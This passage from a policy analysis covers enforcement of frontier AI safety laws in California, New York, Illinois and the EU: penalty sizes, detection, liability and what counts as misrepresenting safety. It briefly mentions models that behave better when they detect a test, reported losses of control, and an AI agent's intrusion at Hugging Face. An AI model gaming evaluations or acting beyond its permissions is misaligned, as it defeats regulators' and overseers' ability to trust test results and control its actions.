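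American penalties are low because legislators reduced them. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. New York also lowered its limits, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even those original limits would not have outweighed a $100 million gain from a single breach. S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have allowed larger penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If a model took $1 billion of computing to train, a repeat offender would have faced a fine of up to $300 million. That maximum would have been enough to deter the example breach if the chance of having to pay it was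 above one third.

Lawyers disagree about what the current penalty limits will achieve. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage companies to comply. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest". The arithmetic supports the second view, because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can incur these penalties, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

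### How to count violations

SB 53 limits the penalty per violation but does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum depends on how a court counts them. If a developer skips a promised test on four models and waits 30 days to correct it, a court might find one violation, four, or 120 (one for each model on each day). The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $4 million or $120 million, and only the last exceeds the gain in the example.

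Small penalties per violation have added up to very large totals under the Unfair Competition Law and a companion statute on false advertising. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted each deceptive communication separately. About 240,000 violations remained after the appeal.

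The range in the OpenAI case is just as wide. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that the company reported as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted every person who received a misleading safety claim, a million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. Judges have discretion over the amount, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, so a court is unlikely to simply multiply the penalty by the number of violations. Still, an old consumer law with a penalty of $2,500 per violation may expose a developer to far larger penalties than the new AI law with its $1 million penalty.

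### Finding breaches and acting on them

In Becker's condition, p is the chance that a breach leads to a penalty. It equals d × a, where d is the chance that an authority finds out about the breach and a is the chance that it then succeeds in imposing a penalty. Suppose the AI Office discovers 30 percent of serious breaches and fines the company in 20 percent of those cases. Then p is 6 percent, just enough for a $2.1 billion fine to deter the example breach. If political pressure leads the office to fine only 10 percent of the breaches it discovers, p falls to 3 percent and the breach becomes profitable again.

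A badly designed fine can reduce detection. Suppose reporting an incident would reveal that a developer broke its own framework, which carries a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53. If the developer hides the incident and is caught, it risks another $1 million for failing to report. With both fines at the maximum, hiding is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds 50 percent. Raising the fine for concealment to $19 million would lower that threshold to 5 percent. The EU partly addresses this problem by setting the same maximum fine for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as for breaking the rules themselves (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

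The authorities have few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, said about 35 worked on enforcement. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said an expansion by 38 people was already under way, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed those posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, puts the need at more than 150 people, without explaining the estimate, and blames slow hiring on EU salaries that cannot compete with industry pay.

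Touzet advises concentrating the staff on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since 35 people can watch five companies much more closely than they can watch several hundred. She also expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months in, the AI Office has announced no fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter that urges EU leaders to go further, from evaluations of models to fines and removal from the market.

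The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", according to Soares. Any large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would risk the same response.

The Google case also shows how far an actual fine can fall below the maximum. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the Commission's fine was less than 3 percent of the maximum. If the Commission fined an AI developer with $70 billion in turnover 3 percent of the AI Act's maximum, the developer would pay $63 million, less than the gain in the example. One case under another law is weak evidence, but a company's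 lawyers will consider the Commission's past fines as well as the legal maximum.

In the United States, enforcement depends mainly on state attorneys general. New York's new AI unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring describe a broad remit that also covers data privacy, digital scams, online safety and technical support for investigations across the attorney general's office, but they don't mention the unit's headcount or budget. The unit will have to divide its attention between frontier developers and operators of harmful chatbots. California's attorney general announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He has since sued a leading developer, which at least shows that his office is willing to act.

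New York's AI oversight office will charge developers fees, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, and Illinois will divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers. This funding could protect the agencies from budget cuts, but it does not by itself pay for litigation, which is the attorney general's job in both states.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

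A state fine also deters companies less if the law behind it might be struck down or overridden. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that the administration considers unconstitutional or pre-empted. The department has moved to join a case against Colorado's law on automated decisions. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general has urged Congress not to stop states from making or enforcing AI laws.

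An executive order cannot cancel a state statute on its own. The administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. But developers can respond to the chance that a law will be canceled before any of these happens. If a developer thinks a state law has a 40 percent chance of being canceled before a case ends, the expected fine drops by 40 percent.

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard. If federal law pre-empted them, the United States would be left with voluntary promises and general laws on fraud, competition and consumer protection. Pre-emption could instead strengthen enforcement if Congress replaced the states' penalty caps with one closer to the EU's, which is a percentage of turnover. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centers, according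 to voter surveys that Uuk cites. That may make it harder to pass a bill that only removes state laws.

### Day-care fines and factory inspections

A small fine can increase the behavior it penalizes, although Becker's formula predicts that a small fine deters a little and a large fine deters more. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After the fourth week, six of the centers began charging parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centers roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The other four centers had no similar increase.

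One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the delay into a service they could buy. Another is that parents had not known how the center might react to lateness, and they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was $3. Both could apply to a frontier developer. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework could only guess at the legal and political consequences. It now knows that the law's penalty for one such breach is at most $1 million.

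The comparison is imperfect because a parent can pay for lateness without breaking any law, whereas Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, does not let directors knowingly break the law for profit. Shareholders can sue directors who do. Compliance departments also tend to treat a statute as an order to follow rather than a choice between complying and paying. These pressures may make a $1 million rule work better than the arithmetic suggests, particularly when the duty is clear and the breach would be hard to explain as a mistake.

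In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of more frequent inspections. Working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, they randomly assigned half of 960 industrial plants to extra inspections, which roughly doubled how often inspectors came. The plants improved their compliance only slightly. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator kept severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for the worst polluters. A plant moderately over the emissions limit could expect little more than another inspection.

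The researchers also estimated that inspections the regulator assigned by its own judgment reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. This supports Touzet's case for concentrating on the most capable developers. It also suggests that more staff at the AI Office would achieve little if their findings never led to a sanction. However, factory inspectors could measure what came out of a chimney, and an AI regulator that reads a developer's own reports does not yet have an equivalent measurement.

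### Escalating sanctions

A very large maximum fine can be hard to use. If the only choices are a letter and a $2.1 billion penalty, a regulator may send letters indefinitely, because the penalty looks absurd for a late document. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, addresses this problem with a pyramid of sanctions. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its withdrawal. The regulator starts near the base, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it cooperates.

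This approach treats well-meaning companies gently and still threatens the others. The severe sanctions at the top make persuasion work, because a company that knows refusal leads to harsher penalties has a reason to settle early. The regulator must therefore be able and willing to escalate. If companies believe it will stop at the second step, the sanctions above that step have no effect.

The EU has most of such a pyramid. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when a company's answers are insufficient. Beyond that, the Commission can demand corrective measures, impose fines and restrict or withdraw the model. The state laws have little above the base. New York and Illinois raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million for repeated violations, but a developer that gains $100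 million from each violation can keep paying the fines. None of the three state laws' penalty sections includes an order to stop a release.

Escalating from warnings to penalties suits harms that are small and repeated. A factory that exceeds its emissions limit in March can receive a warning in April and a fine in June. But a frontier AI developer's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, in which case starting with persuasion would be a mistake. A regulator can start with stronger sanctions for the most dangerous breaches and keep the milder steps for late or incomplete documents.

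### Incentives when the regulator sees only test results

Becker's formula does not cover how a regulator can tell a guilty company from an innocent one. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a regulator with only black-box access, meaning that it can send inputs to a model and see the outputs. The company knows how good its model is, but the regulator has only a limited sample of test results, so a bad model may pass by luck.

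In Singh and colleagues' scheme, a company pays an entry fee C and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets the maximum price the company may charge, depending on the test results. The regulator designs the menu so that every compliant company expects to earn more than C from at least one licence, while a non-compliant company expects to earn no more than C from any of them and therefore stays out of the market. They also describe a version with penalties, in which a non-compliant company's expected penalty must be at least C. This is close to Becker's condition, with a penalty that varies with the evidence.

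They prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant test profiles is closed and convex. A profile is the full range of results a model would produce, with their probabilities. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant profiles is also non-compliant.

Suppose a rule requires a score above 70 percent on both a biology safety test and a cyber safety test. Model A scores 95 and 60, and model B scores 60 and 95, so both fail. A company that sends each request to A or B at random will average 77.5 on both tests and pass, although every answer comes from a model that fails. The regulator can't adjust the licences to exclude this mixture without also excluding an honest company whose single model scores 77.5 on both tests. The mixture's expected earnings from any licence are the average of A's and B's, so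 a licence that is unprofitable for both models is also unprofitable for the mixture, but it is then just as unprofitable for the honest company.

This is a problem for safety checklists, because a developer that fails any item fails the whole checklist, and the resulting set of failures is usually not convex. A regulator can choose a stricter rule that treats all the mixtures as failures, but this also shuts out some companies that deserve to enter.

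The proof depends on the strong assumptions that companies are rational, know how their own models perform and respond to expected profit, and that one company's result does not depend on what its competitors do. It also requires test results to reflect how the service behaves in use, which they would not if a model behaved better when it detected a test. Singh and colleagues checked their method on rules about fairness and misleading patterns in data, not on catastrophic risk. No current AI safety law uses a menu of priced licences. The result matters most in practice for rule design, since a regulator that can inspect documents and internals could simply ask whether a company is mixing models.

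### Liability, insurance and reputation

Some critics of regulation argue that private pressures can substitute for fines. The strongest candidate is liability. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more than a regulator about the cheapest way to do so. Victims can also sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. But the state laws give victims little help. The New York and Illinois laws create no private right to sue over violations. SB 53 lets employees sue over breaches of its whistleblower protections, but only the attorney general can seek its penalties. SB 53 and the Illinois law do preserve remedies under other laws, such as negligence claims.

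Liability works poorly for the disasters that frontier laws target. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cause $500 billion in damage. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so the developer should buy it. But if the developer has only $100 billion in assets, it cannot pay more than that. Its expected liability is then at most $100 million, and skipping the safeguard is more profitable. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

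Gabriel Weil, a law professor who calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance, has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The developer would then pay in advance for harm it could never compensate afterwards. The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of case he has in mind, since the damage was small compared with what similar agents might do elsewhere. Judges would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have not happened, and the proposal would not address a dangerous practice that has not yet caused an accident.

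Insurers can make a company pay every year for a risk that may be far off. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine boilers before and after it insured them, because every explosion cost it money. An AI insurer might likewise insist on tests or refuse to cover a careless developer. But boilers exploded often enough for Hartford to learn which ones were dangerous, and nobody has that kind of record for catastrophic AI accidents. Nuclear power may be a better comparison. Private insurers would not cover a full-scale reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and committed public money to cover part of it. Insurance can also weaken a penalty if the insurer pays it. California bars insurers from covering penalties that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition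 Law.

Reputation can discipline a company only if customers know what they are buying. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as qualities that customers cannot directly assess, which leads customers to rely on published test scores. In their simulation of competing AI companies, scores and customer satisfaction diverge when the tests don't reward what customers need. They built this mismatch into the simulation, which they present as a source of hypotheses rather than evidence about real companies.

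Studies of stock prices give better evidence of when reputation matters. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined 585 American companies that faced enforcement for misreporting their finances. They estimated that damage to reputation cost these companies more than seven times as much as all legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost share value about equal to their legal penalties, with little sign of additional loss from reputational damage. Investors and customers punish a company that has cheated them, but they seem much less bothered by harm to strangers. Hugging Face was such a stranger, as most victims of a catastrophic AI accident would be. Reputation is therefore more likely to restrain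 a developer that lies to investors or customers about safety than one that tests dangerous models at other people's risk.

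## What counts as misrepresenting safety

A developer misrepresents safety when it makes a false or misleading claim about a danger or a safeguard, and the claim would matter to somebody's decision. Leaving out a fact can also be misrepresentation if it makes the developer's other statements misleading. Under the American AI laws, a claim is not a misrepresentation just because it is wrong. A developer that tests a model carefully and reports the results honestly has not misrepresented anything if the model later does something nobody expected.

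Lawyers break misrepresentation into elements: whether there was a statement or a misleading omission, whether it was false, whether it was material, what the speaker knew or should have known, and whether someone must have relied on it. The laws that apply to frontier developers differ on nearly all of these.

### The wording of the laws

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two bans. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

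The bans and the exception also appear almost word for word in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). As in California, the penalties in both cover only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the rule but faces no fine under either.

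The bans apply to any statement, whether in an official report, an interview or a blog post, but they cover few subjects. A developer that lies about how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers does not violate them, because that harm falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, though the lie may still violate consumer law. The bans also apply to exaggerated danger, such as an alarming test result that a company invents to impress investors.

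The first version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to National Law Review. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and the amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the need to prove knowledge and extended the ban beyond those documents, but it dropped the word "omissions".

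Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies it with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", according to the European Commission. Under *Article 91*, a formal request must specify the information wanted, set a deadline and state the possible fines. A provider may let its lawyers answer but remains fully responsible for what they supply. The rule doesn't cover false claims made to the public, such as in a press release, although EU consumer law separately bans misleading marketing.

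Two older bodies of American law cover much more. The federal consumer-protection agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The second, securities law, protects investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company strictly liable for false statements in the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public, as the law firm Robbins Geller explains in *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability for misleading statements*. Rule 10b-5 covers statements connected with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in a private company, but the U.S. Supreme Court has stressed that it reaches only fraud.

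| Rule | Statements covered | State of mind | Silence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | Any statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Exception for honest and reasonable statements | Counts if it makes a statement misleading; separate duties to publish | AGORA; New York State Senate; Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Information for the Commission | Intent or negligence | Incomplete answers count | European Commission |
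| FTC Act | Claims to consumers | No intent needed | Counts if it misleads consumers | FTC |
| Securities Act, Section 11 | Registration statements | No intent needed for the company selling shares | Counts if the law required the fact or its absence misleads | Robbins Geller |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Statements connected with trading in securities | Intent or recklessness | Counts only if it makes a statement misleading | U.S. Supreme Court |

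### Silence about a failed test

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the model fails, and the developer publishes nothing about it. Whether this is misrepresentation depends on what else the developer has said.

In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth, which is accurate but leaves out a critical qualification. Under that rule, a developer may therefore stay silent about the failed biology test but may not announce that "our model passed its safety tests."

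The state AI laws go further by requiring developers to publish some of the facts. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Leaving the failed test out of that summary would be a violation even if every sentence in the summary were true. But the duty covers only assessments under the framework, so a failure in an informal experiment may never appear. Developers also don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. For those, California receives a confidential summary, by default every three months.

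Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator who suspects that a redaction hid a bad result can ask for it.

The EU rule against incomplete information covers omissions most broadly, but it depends on the Commission asking the right question. Legislators can also ban omissions directly, as another Illinois bill would by making it a violation to omit a material fact from a developer's certification.

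### Facts, opinions, promises and sales talk

"We tested for biological risks" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the company ran no such test. It can also mislead when it is true. The FTC judges the overall impression a claim creates, and if reasonable consumers could understand it in two ways, one of them false, the company is liable for the false one. Most readers would assume the test could detect biological risks. If the test consisted of ten questions from a school textbook, the claim is literally true and probably misleading.

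The FTC applies its deception policy together with a policy on advertising substantiation, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement says that tests support the claim, the company must have those tests. Successful testing afterwards does not make the original advertisement lawful.

A true benchmark score can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer correctly reports that its model refused 99 percent of 1,000 dangerous requests. The model refused all 900 that were crude, but only 90 of the 100 that were realistic attempts to trick it, so it helped with one in ten of the realistic attempts. A reader who wants to know whether the safeguards would stop an attacker needs that figure. Publishing it in an appendix may not be enough, since the FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline if reasonable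 readers see only the headline.

The claim "Our model is safe" is harder to classify because it is usually an opinion. The leading case concerns Omnicare, a pharmacy company that told investors it believed its contracts were legal. Pension funds sued after the federal government accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion may imply facts about how the speaker formed it, and if those facts are untrue, the opinion can mislead by omission.

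Biz New Orleans' *U.S. High Court Limits Investor Suits Over Deceptive Comments* reports that Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion, gave the example of a company that says it believes it is obeying the law without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyer's advice. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the Court cited a principle from contract law that someone who hears an opinion may be entitled to assume the speaker knows enough to justify it and knows nothing incompatible with it.

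Under Omnicare's reasoning, an AI company's statement that "we believe our model is safe" would be misleading if nobody had tested the model, or if the company's own safety team had advised against release. One evaluator's doubts would probably not be enough, because the Court also held that an opinion isn't misleading just because the speaker knows of a fact that weighs against it. Omnicare interpreted Section 11, so it does not bind a state court reading SB 53, but its reasoning fits well. The FTC takes a similar approach and can act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it.

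Puffery is the legal term for exaggerated sales talk that ordinary customers do not take seriously, such as "the world's most thoughtful AI company". The FTC generally ignores such claims, but it rejected the puffery defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other exaggerated claims would lead customers to give the phrase more weight. By the same reasoning, "safe" may be puffery on a billboard, but readers who see it beside a table of test results will think the results support it.

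The promise "We will pause if our model reaches this threshold" is false from the start if the company does not intend to keep it, and misleading if nobody at the company checks whether the model has reached the threshold. A company that made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind did not lie when it made it. The state laws deal with this case by separately requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a promise written into a framework is binding. AEI sees holding developers to their safety commitments as a merit of mandated transparency.

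But a developer may change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. On a literal reading, a company could drop its promise to pause, release the model the next day, and tell the public several weeks later. It would break the ban on false statements only if someone at the company claimed in the meantime that the old promise still applied.

A forecast, such as "our next model will not be able to design a virus", is closer to an opinion than a promise, because the developer doesn't fully control the outcome. Federal securities law protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them. The facts behind a forecast are easier to check. If the developer says it extrapolated from five earlier models, an investigator can ask to see those results.

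### Materiality

A false statement matters legally only if it is material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions. If a developer says it ran 200 tests when it ran 198, nobody would decide anything differently, but many people would if the two missing tests were the only ones on biological weapons. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, so a developer could rarely defend a false safety claim to consumers by calling it unimportant.

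Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and magnitude. This test is useful for catastrophic risks, whose probabilities may be tiny. A 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage amounts to an expected loss of $50 million, so a company cannot dismiss the risk as too unlikely to mention.

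Unlike the FTC's policy and securities law, the state AI laws do not specify whose decision a misrepresentation must affect. An official deciding whether to investigate would care a great deal about a danger that falls mostly on strangers, but investors may care little. California's legislature said it aimed to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information", which suggests that their decisions should count, but a court will have to settle the question.

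Some minor falsehoods carry penalties whether or not they are material. New York and Illinois can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in its registration filing, which lists its owners, addresses and contacts. The good-faith exception, which covers honest mistakes about catastrophic risk, does not apply to these filings.

### Good faith and reliance

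The good-faith exception was a late concession in California. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The exception applies only if the speaker was honest and the statement was reasonable at the time.

The second part matters most in a large company. Suppose the press office announces that a model passed every biology test, unaware that the evaluation team had recorded a failure the day before. Under a rule against knowingly false statements, the company could argue that the writer believed the announcement. Under SB 53 that belief is not enough, because it is hardly reasonable to announce test results without asking the people who ran the tests.

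The state laws are still more lenient than ordinary advertising law, which gives a shampoo company no good-faith defense if its false claim about hair loss deceives customers. But a state can fine a large AI developer for a first violation, while the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. A more serious weakness of the state laws is that "reasonable" may come to mean whatever most developers do. If all of them test for biological risks with a short questionnaire, a company that calls its model safe on that basis may look reasonable, much as courts came to accept grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

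None of the state AI laws requires proof that anyone relied on the false statement. The FTC does not need such proof either, because its test is whether a claim is likely to mislead. An attorney general can therefore sue over a false safety claim before the model has hurt anyone. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove reliance. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must do so, although courts presume reliance for widely traded shares on the theory that the market price reflects public statements. The victim of a catastrophic accident would probably not have read the developer's safety claims, and so could not sue for fraud over them.

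### The argument for penalties

The case for punishing false safety claims rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators depend on what developers tell them.
2. Developers gain from overstating safety.
3. Outsiders can seldom check.
4. Unpunished falsehood therefore undermines every other safety rule.

The first premise describes the American laws well, since they mostly require companies to write frameworks, summaries and incident reports. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting by developers had not been consistent or sufficient, so it made reporting mandatory. The outside audits in Illinois should somewhat reduce the reliance on what companies write.

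The second premise is usually true, because a model that seems safer is easier to sell and attracts less scrutiny. Developers sometimes gain from making a model sound dangerous, since a model that could cause a catastrophe must also be very capable, and investors pay for capability. But a company answering a regulator's question about a particular safeguard has little reason to understate how well it works.

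The third premise draws support from a contrast with ordinary consumer goods. Under its policy statement, the FTC is cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. A frontier model's resistance to misuse is much harder to judge, since a customer can use the model every day for a year without learning whether it would help a terrorist.

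Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. If every developer tells the truth, the regulator receives 80 reports of safety, all of them correct. If half the developers of dangerous models lie, it receives 90, of which 10, or about 11 percent, are false. If all of them lie, it receives 100 and learns nothing from them. Honest developers also suffer, because the regulator can no longer tell them from the others. Rules that depend on the reports, such as a duty to add safeguards above a danger threshold, then miss the models they were meant to cover.

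The third premise also creates a problem for the argument, because if outsiders can't check safety claims, an attorney general may be unable to prove that one was false. But an investigator can demand documents that the public never sees. The National Law Review advises AI companies to expect regulators to compare their public statements with what their engineers and internal tests showed. It also reports that the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 on how the deception rules apply to claims about what AI models do and how accurate they are. Even if a company hides a failed test from the public, the people who ran it know the result, and SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report violations to the attorney general.

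### Saying less

A rule against false statements gives a company a reason to make fewer statements. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the ban encourages AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and that staying silent in interviews and posts is probably safer still. The Omnicare decision raised a similar worry. Kagan answered that if the decision "chills misleading opinions, that is all to the good", and she saw no reason why it should discourage companies from giving investors useful information.

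Mandatory disclosure answers part of the objection, because a large developer cannot avoid the ban by publishing no framework. It can still write a vague one, however. The state laws also require summaries of test results but do not set a level of detail, so a company that once published fifty candid pages may comply with two carefully worded paragraphs.

Mandatory disclosure also does not cover what employees volunteer. If a researcher wants to write that the company's newest model frightens her, the good-faith exception would protect an honest and reasonable warning, but a cautious company lawyer may still see a legal risk and no commercial benefit in publishing it. Legislators could make companies less reluctant to publish warnings by exempting them altogether and punishing only false reassurance. Developers could then exaggerate danger without penalty, but this would probably harm the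 public less than leaving warnings unpublished.

### Uncertain science

Safety testing is new and experts disagree about what the tests show, so critics can fairly ask how a court could call a safety claim false when nobody knows the truth. The Supreme Court had a similar concern in Omnicare, where it refused to let investors second-guess "inherently subjective and uncertain assessments", as quoted by Courthouse News.

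Claims about what a company did are much easier to prove or disprove than claims about what a model might do. Nobody may know whether a model could help a terrorist build a weapon, but the company's records should show whether it ran the test, what score the model received, and whether anyone lowered the passing mark afterwards. The good-faith exception therefore gives developers little protection on these factual questions, though it does protect them on the uncertain ones.

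A legislature could also require developers to state how confident they are. "We are 95 percent confident that outside testers will not defeat this safeguard within a month" is more informative than "our safeguards are robust", and it can be checked against what happens. If a developer made 20 such claims, one failure would be expected and would prove nothing. Five failures would need explaining, because if the developer's 95 percent confidence were justified and the claims were independent, five or more would fail only about 0.3 percent of the time.

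This method needs many claims whose outcomes are known soon. It cannot test a statement that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, because nobody will observe enough catastrophes to check. A court could examine only whether the company believed the number and had a basis for it. None of the three state laws requires companies to state their confidence as a number.

### Free speech

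The US Constitution limits the government's power to punish or compel speech, but it does not protect misleading advertising, so the FTC has wide freedom to act against it. The FTC (2016) expressly limited a policy statement on deceptive advertising to commercial speech. SB 53's ban has no such limit, so it would cover a chief executive's newspaper article on whether AI threatens humanity, which looks more like political debate than advertising. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the main opinion rejected the idea that false statements lose protection simply because they are false.

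The objection is much weaker for statements to officials and customers. Laws against fraud and lying to the government are old, and the main opinion in Alvarez accepted both. An attorney general would have a more secure first case with a false incident report or a misleading product document than with a newspaper article. The good-faith exception also weakens the objection, because it leaves room for sincere disagreement about the danger.

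Mandatory disclosure raises a separate problem, compelled speech. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a state may require advertisers to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), however, a federal appeals court kept on hold a California law requiring online businesses to write reports on the risk that children would see harmful material on their services. The court thought the law probably forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject.

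A developer could make the same argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would reply that SB 53 requires disclosures about a company's own product and tests, which are closer to a safety label than to an opinion about what children should read. Requiring statements of confidence would weaken that reply, especially if a developer had to give the probability that its model will cause a disaster, which is close to an opinion. A test's margin of error is a fact, so lawmakers who want numbers could more easily defend a requirement to report it. If a court struck down one of SB 53's speech provisions, the rest of the law could survive because its provisions are severable.

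## Cases over false safety claims

The best-known completed cases over false claims about AI involve products narrower than a frontier model, but they are still the best guide to how an authority proves such a claim false and what the company then pays.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

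Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the longer video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

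Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play it in full at their meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection. The staff knew about the dragging but chose to rely on the video rather than point it out. Even by the firm's account, officials had to notice the dragging, the most important fact, on their own.

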